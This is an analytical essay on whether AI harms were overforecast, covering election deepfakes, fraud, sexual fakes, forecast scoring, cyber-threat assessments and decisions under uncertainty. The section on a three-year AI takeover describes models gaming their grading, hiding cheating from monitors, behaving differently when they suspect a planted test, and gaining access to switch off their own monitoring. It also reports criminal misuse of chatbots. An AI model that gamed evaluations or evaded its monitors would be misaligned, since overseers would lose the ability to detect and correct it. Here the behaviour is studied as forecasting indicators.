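Most claims that a deepfake decided an election lack evidence for the last step, that it changed the result. People often cite Slovakia, where fake audio circulated just before the September 2023 election. According to Lawfare, the leader of the liberal party seemed to discuss rigging votes and raising the price of beer in the recording. Nobody measured how many people believed it. His party finished about 148,000 votes behind the winner, so to change who came first, the audio would have had to make about 74,000 people switch from his party to the winner or keep about 148,000 of his voters at home.

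*The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, from Harvard's Ash Center, found it unclear whether any of the AI fakes of 2024 had a real effect. PolitiFact reported that AI did not drive the spread of two of the biggest false stories of that year's US campaign, that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was botching its hurricane relief.

### The midterms of November 2026

Two years later, campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, gives running totals in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports the group's October count.

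| 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that final spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but it can hardly explain all of it.

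The total is mostly what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them, and they could have bought the same airtime for ordinary ads. AdImpact, the company whose estimates Wesleyan uses, had projected about $10.8 billion of political advertising for the cycle, so AI ads made up less than 2% of that. The count also includes any ad that sponsors "generated or enhanced" with AI, whether the software invented a speech or only a background. Wesleyan calls the count an underestimate because sponsors often don't disclose AI. In September, 69% of the ads it had found carried no AI disclaimer, and by October more than 70% of videos lacked one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

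Some of the ads were plainly deceptive, or at least showed scenes that never happened. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes a conservative nonprofit's AI-generated attacks on a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

*Why didn’t AI ‘happen’ in 2024’s elections?*, by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, gave as one reason that professionals do not make fake material about their opponents, because it is bad for the campaign. This popular explanation no longer holds, since some professionals were making such material by 2026. The group's other reasons, that most people are hard to persuade and that others point out the fakes, concern later steps and have held up better.

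Paid advertising also gives a fake the audience that most fakes fail to reach, because the sponsor buys it. Even so, AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the result of the vote, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content, reports that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

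These are judgements from the first three weeks after the vote, not measurements of the ads' effects. The election results can't show those effects, because sponsors spend most on close races, where a narrow win or loss would have been likely anyway. Measuring them would take an experiment that randomly assigns which voters see an ad. In September, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers in one study tended to prefer ads made by people, but preferring an ad is different from voting because of it.

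The striking result on AI persuasion came from conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans chat with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in earlier elections. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

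That is evidence that AI can help with the belief step, where cheap video helps least. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and few voters seek one. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who asked about politics mostly wanted facts, such as the date of the vote, and rarely asked whom to vote for.

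Chatbots can also do harm with no attacker involved. In tests that Bode and Groome describe, about 92 to 95% of answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, and fewer were when the question was in Spanish. If 8% of American adults, about 21 million people, had each asked one such question, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer. Most would probably have found the right one elsewhere, but anyone who missed the vote because of a wrong answer would have been harmed even if the race wasn't close.

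One foreign operation that autumn did use AI to help distribute its stories. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Iranian operatives invented seven journalists with ChatGPT and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. The operatives needed to fool only a few editors to reach those outlets' readers. A claim that AI does nothing for distribution is therefore too strong, although small outlets are a slow way to reach a whole country.

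### Where the harm arrived

In four of the 78 cases in the WIRED database, criminals used fake videos of politicians for financial scams rather than to influence votes. Kapoor and Narayanan set these cases aside as a different problem and noted that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing.

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the financial officer and several colleagues, which the criminals had built from existing recordings. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

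The message had failed at the belief step, and the attack would have stopped there without the AI video. Cheap political fakes seldom get an attack past a step that would otherwise have stopped it.

Official loss figures show that impersonation is a huge business, but they don't show how much AI has added. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims. Its category of business email compromise covers criminals who pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment:

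| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses from all internet crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.8 billion | $16.6 billion |

Voice and video cloning became cheap between 2022 and 2024, but losses in the category closest to the Arup case stayed flat. Total losses rose steeply, largely because of fake investments, where AI may help with the conversations. The figures for those years don't separate scams that used AI from the rest, and many victims never report their losses. The Arup case was far from typical, with a loss about 200 times that of the average victim in the 2024 table.

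**Sexual images.** This harm appeared first, and its link to AI is the clearest. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them nonconsensual pornography. In January 2024 one post of fake sexual images of Taylor Swift got more than 45 million views before X removed it. Most victims are not famous. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make naked images of more than 20 girls they knew.

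The scale was different again two years later, when Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based that estimate on a sample and included images of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not establish how many images showed real people who had not agreed, but even a small fraction would mean a great many victims.

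Sexual fakes are also used in politics. Lawfare lists a fake video showing an opposition lawmaker in Bangladesh wearing a bikini, which could damage her standing in a conservative country whether or not it affected the vote.

### Why these harms and not the other

| | Election fake | Impersonation fraud | Sexual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to see it | Many thousands of voters | One person | The victim's acquaintances, or only the victim |
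| Who has to believe it | Undecided voters | One person | Nobody |
| Time for others to correct it | Days | Minutes or hours | A correction does not undo the harm |
| Do attempts compete? | Yes, for attention | Hardly | No |

A fake sexual image of a real person does harm as soon as the victim learns that it exists, even if every viewer knows it is fake. Hardly any steps remain between making the image and causing harm, so an app that makes production easy removes almost the only obstacle. Before such apps, a schoolboy needed real skill with editing software to make such an image.

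Fraud has more steps, but the criminal needs to get only one person through them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all fake calls reach their target, 5% of those targets believe the caller, and 40% of the believers pay before anyone checks. Then 1% of calls succeed, a hundred times the rate of the invented election fake. If a cloned voice doubles the share who believe, it doubles the money stolen. The calls also barely compete with one another, so ten times as many bring in about ten times as much money until the public learns to hang up. That calculation was absurd for elections but is roughly right here.

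The criminal also keeps the money, whereas someone who fakes a political video at most slightly improves the chance of an outcome that millions of others also influence. An employee alone on a call has no one to help check whether it is real, while a candidate has a press office, rivals and reporters eager to expose a fake.

If this explanation is right, AI should add most to political harm where the target is one person or a small group. Examples that a count of viral videos would miss include a fake call to an election official, a sexual deepfake that drives a woman out of a campaign, and a message to an editor from an invented reporter.

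### The slow erosion of trust

Defenders of the original warnings make a good argument that the chain of steps ends at the wrong harm. Fakes may cause damage by making people doubt everything, even if no fake ever decides an election. A fake that journalists expose could still contribute, because the exposure reminds people that video can be faked.

Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported the worry that voters would start to doubt what is real. The experts CNA consulted after the midterms thought the real harm may be deeper divisions and lower trust. Election officials, who regard trust as their most valuable asset, told researchers that AI content might undermine it. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist quoted by PolitiFact, thought deepfakes had already been fairly effective in 2024 at stirring up hostility between parties.

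Some experiments support the mechanism. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, found that politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support. This worked for written reports but hardly at all for video, so at the time of those experiments people still trusted video more than the theory would suggest.

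Measuring such a change outside the laboratory is hard. Suppose fakes lower trust in the news by one percentage point a year, and a pollster asks 1,000 new people each year. Two such polls can differ by about four points through chance alone, and it would take around six years before comparing the first and latest polls had an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Trust was also falling before the word "deepfake" came into use. Gallup, the American polling company, found that the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio dropped from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, which is also an average of one point a year.

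Warnings about fakes may do some of the same damage. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that alarm could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. If so, either the ads or the coverage of them could explain a fall in trust after the midterms.

Because the erosion of trust is hard to measure, estimates of it should be very uncertain. The lack of evidence doesn't support the claim that it is happening, and the quiet elections don't refute it, because they tested a different harm. An experiment could test which view is right. Researchers could show political deepfakes to one randomly chosen group, news reports warning about deepfakes to a second, and neither to a third, then ask all three whether a set of genuine videos is real. If they repeated this every year with the same questions, a growing gap between the first and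 third groups would be evidence that the fakes themselves erode trust, and a gap between the second and third would show the trust lost because of the warnings.

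## Writing forecasts that can be scored

Nobody can prove some of the best-known warnings wrong, Amodei's on biological weapons among them, because the people who issued them never wrote down what would count as a failure. A forecaster avoids this by fixing six things in advance:

1. The event, described as something that somebody counts.
2. The deadline, as a date.
3. The probability, as a number.
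4. The resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the forecast came true.
5. The data source that the rule relies on.
6. Intermediate indicators, which should move before the deadline if the forecast is on course.

### From a warning to a forecast

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that in the coming months Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). His statement is clear enough as a call to replace old software, but as a forecast it leaves almost everything undefined.

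"Incidents" could mean at least three things. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) says that in the year to August 2026 the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, 337 needed its support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant. Raw reports are the worst choice for a forecast, because one break-in at a shared provider can produce thousands of them, as happened in Japan. The count of nationally significant incidents is better, though it depends on how NCSC staff judge severity.

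"Unprecedented rise" is ambiguous too. The last three annual counts of nationally significant incidents are 89, 204 and 80, so the biggest recent rise was 115 incidents, or 129%. Next year's count would have to reach 184 to be a bigger rise in percentage terms, 196 to be a bigger rise in number, and 205 to be a record. Any of these thresholds will do if the forecaster chooses it before the data arrive, but the record is the easiest to explain.

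The probability is also missing. "Real prospect" is not on the British government's official probability scale. The nearest term, "realistic possibility", means 40% to just under 50%, so the forecaster could pick 40%.

The rule should take its number from the NCSC's review, because news coverage can misstate such figures. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the twelve months to May 2026, and linked around 75% of them to states. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, gives the same number for a five-month period and attributes all the incidents to states.

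| Part | Horne's warning | Version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unprecedented rise in incidents | More than 204 nationally significant incidents |
| Deadline | Coming months | 31 August 2027, counting from 1 September 2026 |
| Probability | Real prospect | 40% |
| Resolution criteria | None | True at 205 or more; void if the NCSC changes its rating system |
| Data source | None | The NCSC's 2027 annual review |
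| Intermediate indicators | None | Any partial count the NCSC gives before then; the number of flaws that attackers exploit |

The "void" clause matters because a fall from 204 to 80 in a single year could reflect a change in how the NCSC rates incidents. The forecaster should also write down how the indicators would change the probability. For instance, a count above 100 by the end of February might raise it to 70%, and one below 40 might cut it to 10%.

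Rewriting Horne's claim as a forecast loses part of its meaning, because a count of incidents can't test his explanation for the rise, that attackers can now exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. That explanation needs its own forecast, but the NCSC doesn't yet publish the data to score one.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

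| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can therefore expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, but a worse score of 0.25 for exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50%.

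Forecasters can still get good scores by answering easy questions. Someone who had said every year since 1991 that there was a 1% chance of a cyberattack paralysing the United States would have a nearly perfect score of 0.0001, even if they knew nothing about computers. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions, or for comparing a forecaster with the base rate.

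### Three official assessments

The NCSC has forecast AI's effect on hacking three times. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028.

British intelligence analysts use words with fixed probability ranges, so a reader can turn their judgements into numbers. In the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35%, "likely" 55 to 75% and "highly likely" 80 to 90%. "Almost certain" starts at about 95%.

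| Judgement | Official words | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | | |
| More advanced uses of AI in hacking appear before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Held: no known case |
| Only attackers with expertise, good data and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely, 80–90% | Failed during 2025 |
| AI gives less-skilled attackers no help in moving through a network | No probability | Probably too low |
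| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain, 95% or more | Can't be scored: nobody measured AI's part |
| **May 2025** | | |
| Criminals use AI more by 2027 | Highly likely, 80–90% | Held |
| A wider range of attackers gets AI hacking tools | Highly likely, 80–90% | Held |
| AI tools bring more attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 | Almost certain, 95% or more | Held |
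| Fully automated advanced attacks arrive by 2027 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Came early in tests, not seen in real use |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Can't be scored: no measure of vulnerability |
| **November 2026** | | |
| Ransomware with AI-powered malware hits British critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | Open |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI for hacking by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | Open, and "routinely" needs a definition |

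Five of these judgements have both a probability and a fairly clear outcome. If we take the middle of each range, they score 0.09, 0.72, 0.02, 0.02 and almost 0, an average of 0.17, most of which comes from the second judgement. The evidence against that judgement is the criminal who used Claude to extort 17 organisations in 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this criminal as having limited technical skills, a description that originally came from Anthropic.

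The NCSC could dispute the dates. Its 2024 assessment covered "the next two years" but made some judgements only "to 2025". If that means up to the first day of 2025, the second judgement also held, and the average falls to 0.03. The new ransomware forecast's deadline is also ambiguous. EconoTimes took "by 2028" to mean before 2028 begins, while The Straits Times' headline gave Britain two years from November 2026. An attack in the spring of 2028 would fulfil the forecast only on the second reading.

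In its 2025 judgement on automation, the NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". By December 2026 AI models had taken over AISI's Zero Energy network without human help, but the network was undefended, and people still supervised the real attacks of that autumn. A judge who counts laboratory tests would give the NCSC a score of about 0.49 for its 30% forecast, while one who counts only real attacks would give it 0.09 if none is carried out without human help before the deadline.

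The NCSC was better at forecasting attack techniques than at forecasting who could carry them out. In 2025 it thought AI would "highly likely" improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack, and in November 2026 it was still finding old methods. But it was too slow to see how little skill, data and money attackers would soon need. The 2024 assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI and advised keeping that assumption under review. This was sensible, but without a definition of a breakthrough, the NCSC could use the assumption to excuse almost any wrong forecast.

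In 2024 the NCSC also named an indicator in advance, writing that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. Attacks can change in these ways for many other reasons, so the indicator could have seemed to confirm the forecast even if the forecast was wrong.

In June 2026 Horne gave a separate forecast that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported this as "likely", while Computer Weekly said hackers "will" do it. On 8 July the government told Parliament that it was "highly likely", according to EconoTimes. If no such attacks happen, a forecaster who took the middle of each range would score 0.42 for "likely", 0.72 for "highly likely" and 1.00 for "will". The NCSC may have become more confident between June and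 July, but the "will" came from the press.

The ABC News headline *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) also states the ransomware forecast without a probability, though the article's first sentence includes "likely". Anyone scoring an agency's forecasts should use the agency's own wording, because journalists often drop the word that makes a forecast scoreable.

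### How AI forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 with domain experts and superforecasters. When it scored the early results in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, so their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84. Superforecasters had also given chances of 7 to 20% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks, and experts 21 to 44%.

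Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, found the same when he scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

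Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems was about 33 times what he expected, even though he was more bullish than most. He deserves credit for publishing the miss, but the finding that bullish people were closer to the truth also suits him. The forecasts he scored are also far from independent, because the same burst of progress surprised nearly everyone.

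This record is hard to use. For example, in April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Earlier forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, which suggests that these dates are too late, but not by how much. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single one where AI lags could also delay the date by decades.

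Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check how accurate its forecasters are. They also found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. In one expert survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

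A forecast date that keeps moving in the same direction is a warning sign. A forecaster who has taken everything into account should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. If the revisions keep going one way, the forecaster could have made a larger one at the start.

### Too low on capability, too high on harm?

These results give good support to the claim that people underestimate what AI can do, since the main exceptions, Todd's company leaders, overestimated it only slightly. Whether people also overestimate the damage AI causes depends on the type of harm.

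Warnings that AI fakes would decide the 2024 elections overstated the threat, as did earlier warnings that a cyberattack would paralyse the United States. But in 2026, CSIS and Hutchins both underestimated how soon attackers would adopt AI agents. The NCSC also underestimated the threat in 2024, when it expected only well-resourced experts to make sophisticated use of AI. Forecasts have tended to overestimate harms that require many steps AI does little to help with, and to underestimate crimes where AI removes the main obstacle.

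In the Active Site laboratory trial, far fewer novices with AI succeeded than the median forecaster expected. Fewer novices without AI succeeded than expected too, so part of the mistake was about how hard the work was. The median forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is inside the trial's margin of error, so the trial doesn't show that forecasters overestimated how much AI helps.

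These groups are also hard to compare. Most of the capability forecasts come from tournaments, where people try to be accurate, while most of the harm forecasts come from officials and campaigners, who also want people to act. The difference may come from who was forecasting rather than what they forecast. A fair test would ask the same people for numbers on both kinds of question and then score them. The laboratory forecast did this, but for only one trial.

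### A takeover within three years

Some claims have to be evaluated before they can be scored. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that nobody knew how to keep a superintelligence under control.

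The claim has a deadline, November 2029, but "high" could mean almost any number, since many people would call even a 10% chance of such a disaster high. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% probability that humans would build AI that takes over, without so short a deadline. Suppose he now means 20% by 2029.

The score will be useful only if no takeover happens. In that case, Christiano will get 0.04 and a sceptic who said 1% will get 0.0001. The sceptic's score is better, but it is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because both forecasters thought a quiet three years was the likelier outcome. A reader who started out giving the two views equal credence should lower their credence in Christiano's only from 50% to about 45%.

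Nearer questions can do more. His worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. For a takeover to follow, this behaviour would have to persist in stronger models, people would have to fail to catch it, and the models would need enough ability and access to win. Each step suggests something to measure by the end of 2027:

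| Step | What to measure | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models game their grading | Share of runs in which outside testers catch new models cheating | Steady or rising | Falls close to zero |
| People fail to catch it | Share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that monitors detect | Falls as models improve | Stays near 100% |
| Models have enough ability | Length of projects finished alone; share of AI research that AI does | Several weeks; over half | Little change |
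| Models have enough access | Share of agents that could change or switch off their own monitoring | Rises | Falls close to zero |

Sarma and colleagues proposed the two thresholds for ability as signs that planners should stop assuming advanced AI is far away, but meeting either threshold would not show that the AI wanted power.

How much a result should change a reader's estimate depends on how likely that result is if a takeover is coming and if one isn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeover is coming, and expects the cheating rate to fall close to zero half the time if it isn't, but only 15% of the time if it is. A fall would then lower the reader's estimate to 7%, and no fall would raise it to 30%. Someone whose confidence would rise either way isn't using the indicator as a test.

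The most serious objection is that these measures may not track the risk of a takeover. The measured rate of cheating would also fall if a model learned to hide it. If a fall is 40% likely in a world heading for a takeover, rather than 15%, seeing one lowers the reader's estimate of a takeover only from 20% to 17%. A rise is therefore more trustworthy evidence than a fall. Planting misbehaviour helps, because testers then know how many cases there are to find, but a clever model might behave differently when it suspects a plant. There may also be no gradual warning if models cooperate until they are strong enough not to.

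People who disagree about existential risk from AI have found few indicators that would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and matter most to both sides. The answer to one of the best questions would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, on average.

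That question was about this century, though, while Christiano's claim is about three years. Near-term indicators are stronger evidence when the deadline is shorter, because there is less time for a late surprise. If models are still easy to monitor in 2028 and still fail at long tasks, a takeover by November 2029 becomes much less plausible, whatever one thinks about the risk by 2100.

### Networks of probabilities

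Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, argue that companies' danger thresholds for AI hacking are weakly connected to evidence and often rely on capability tests alone. Terms such as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets" have no numbers attached. One of the more precise thresholds, from the AI company Magic, includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure.

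Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items leading into it. They use phishing as a worked example and break it down into how convincing the messages are, how well criminals choose targets, how much of the process is automated, how many messages go out and what defenders do.

A tiny network with invented numbers shows how this works. The chance that a phishing message succeeds depends on whether the criminal uses AI and whether the target's email filter does:

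| | Older filter | AI-improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal without AI | 1% | 0.5% |
| Criminal with AI | 4% | 1% |

If 80% of criminals use AI and half of targets have the better filter, the overall success rate is 2.15%. The rate is 0.9% for targets with the better filter and 3.4% for those without it. It is 2.5% for criminals who use AI and 0.75% for those who don't, so in this example knowing about the filter is more useful than knowing about AI use. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If a message succeeds, the probability that its sender used AI rises from 80% to 93%.

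This accounts for dependence between causes, which multiplying averages does not, and analysts can update it with a new test result without starting again. Two analysts can also find their disagreements more easily by comparing their tables entry by entry.

The drawback is that an analyst has to guess many of the probabilities. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and nobody has data for most of them. An answer built on these guesses can still have two decimal places. Several entries may also rest on one source. For example, most of the incidents that Jackson and colleagues begin with come from Anthropic's own reports. An analyst who entered these incidents in different parts of a network as if they were independent would count the same evidence more than once.

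A network's forecasts also need to be scored. The network outputs a probability, and the only way to learn whether its tables are accurate is to have it forecast things that will soon be known, such as the share of phishing messages that succeed in companies' own tests next quarter.

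## Acting before the evidence is complete

Even with a forecast of how likely a threat is, a hospital or government still has to decide how to respond. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and reports of real attacks tend to arrive months late. The right choice depends on how much harm the threat could do as well as how likely it is, so a claim that is probably hype can still be worth acting on.

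### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if the threat turned out to be real. If the threat has probability *p* of being real, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Meteorologists use the same rule to work out when fruit growers should protect their trees from frost.

If acting costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, it is worth doing when the claim has more than a 2% chance of being true. A company that thinks the claim is 95% likely to be false should still act.

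This assumes that the action averts the whole loss, which is rare. If it averts only a fraction *r*, the threshold rises to *C*/(*rL*):

| Share of the loss averted | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | Never (it only breaks even if the threat is certain) |

People argue for months about whether a threat is real but spend much less time on how well the proposed defence would work. Yet halving the estimated effectiveness of the defence affects the decision as much as halving the estimated probability that the threat is real.

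The rule also shows which disagreements matter. Probability estimates for the invented claim about AI agents paralysing the United States ranged from 5% to 71%, depending on the reference class. Someone whose threshold for acting is 2% should act on any of those estimates without settling the argument, but someone whose threshold is 30% needs to settle it and should be willing to pay for evidence. Suppose an action costs $6 million and would avert a $20 million loss that the reader thinks is 20% likely. Doing nothing costs $4 million on average, which is less than acting. With an independent test that would confirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 8% of the time, acting only if the test confirms the claim costs about $2.1 million on average. The test is therefore worth up to $1.9 million, provided that the result arrives in time.

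The rule works badly for very large losses. A company should act below the threshold if the loss would bankrupt it, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The rule also lets anyone justify almost any expense by naming a big enough loss. A claimed loss of $50 trillion would justify spending $1 million at odds of one in 50 million, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell one in 50 million from one in 50 billion.

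### False alarms and missed shifts

An organisation that acts on every claim it thinks is 3% likely to be true will find that about 97% of those actions were unnecessary. The rule is supposed to work that way, but the results look terrible. Each false alarm uses up money, takes staff and attention away from duller problems such as old passwords, and makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

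Suppose a false alarm cuts the share of organisations that heed the next warning from 80% to 60%. If that warning has a 10% chance of being right and $50 million is again at stake, the lost trust costs $1 million on average, as much as the original action. Including this cost raises the threshold for acting from 2% to about 4%. Agencies that warn the public should therefore be somewhat slower to act than a company protecting only itself.

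An organization that misses a real shift loses time that more spending often can't recover. The NCSC expects hacking ability like that of the Astra models to reach open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. A company that needs 18 months to replace an old system would have had to start by the beginning of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to finish by mid-2027. If it waited for the evidence, it is left with cruder options, such as disconnecting the system.

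### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers spent years repairing them, and the US Commerce Department estimated that the work cost the United States about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been hype.

A warning that people heed can look just like one that was never true. This is often called the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for something else, that a measure can help a population a lot while doing little for each person in it.)

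The Y2K bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed for several days.

Sceptics pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had prepared much less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems at New Year. This is good evidence against the most extreme predictions, that unprepared countries would lose power, banking and transport. It also suggests that the most anxious countries gained little from the last part of their spending.

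Comparing prepared and unprepared countries can't show that the Y2K repairs were unnecessary. Unprepared countries ran a lot of software that American companies had already fixed. If 90% of a country's important systems came with such fixes, the country got most of the protection without paying for it, and the comparison only tests the value of repairing the other 10%. Some of these countries also depended less on computers, and those that started late could copy what others had learned. Comparing prepared and unprepared small firms within one country removes some of these differences, but the unprepared firms still benefited from software that had already been fixed.

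Engineers had a better test before 2000, which was to set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watch what failed. Someone who wants to know whether a warning was justified should look for similar evidence of what happens where nobody acted.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine them first on a less risky Opus model. Its eventual goal was to release models of this class widely. Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, even though he did not get access himself.

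Others thought the decision to limit access to Mythos Preview was marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that mostly didn't come true. Cost may also have been a motive. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, Mythos Preview cost roughly five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, which would have made it awkward to offer to everyone. But a company can have selfish reasons for a decision that is also right, and the evidence that Mythos Preview could build working exploits was far stronger than any evidence OpenAI had of GPT-2's dangers.

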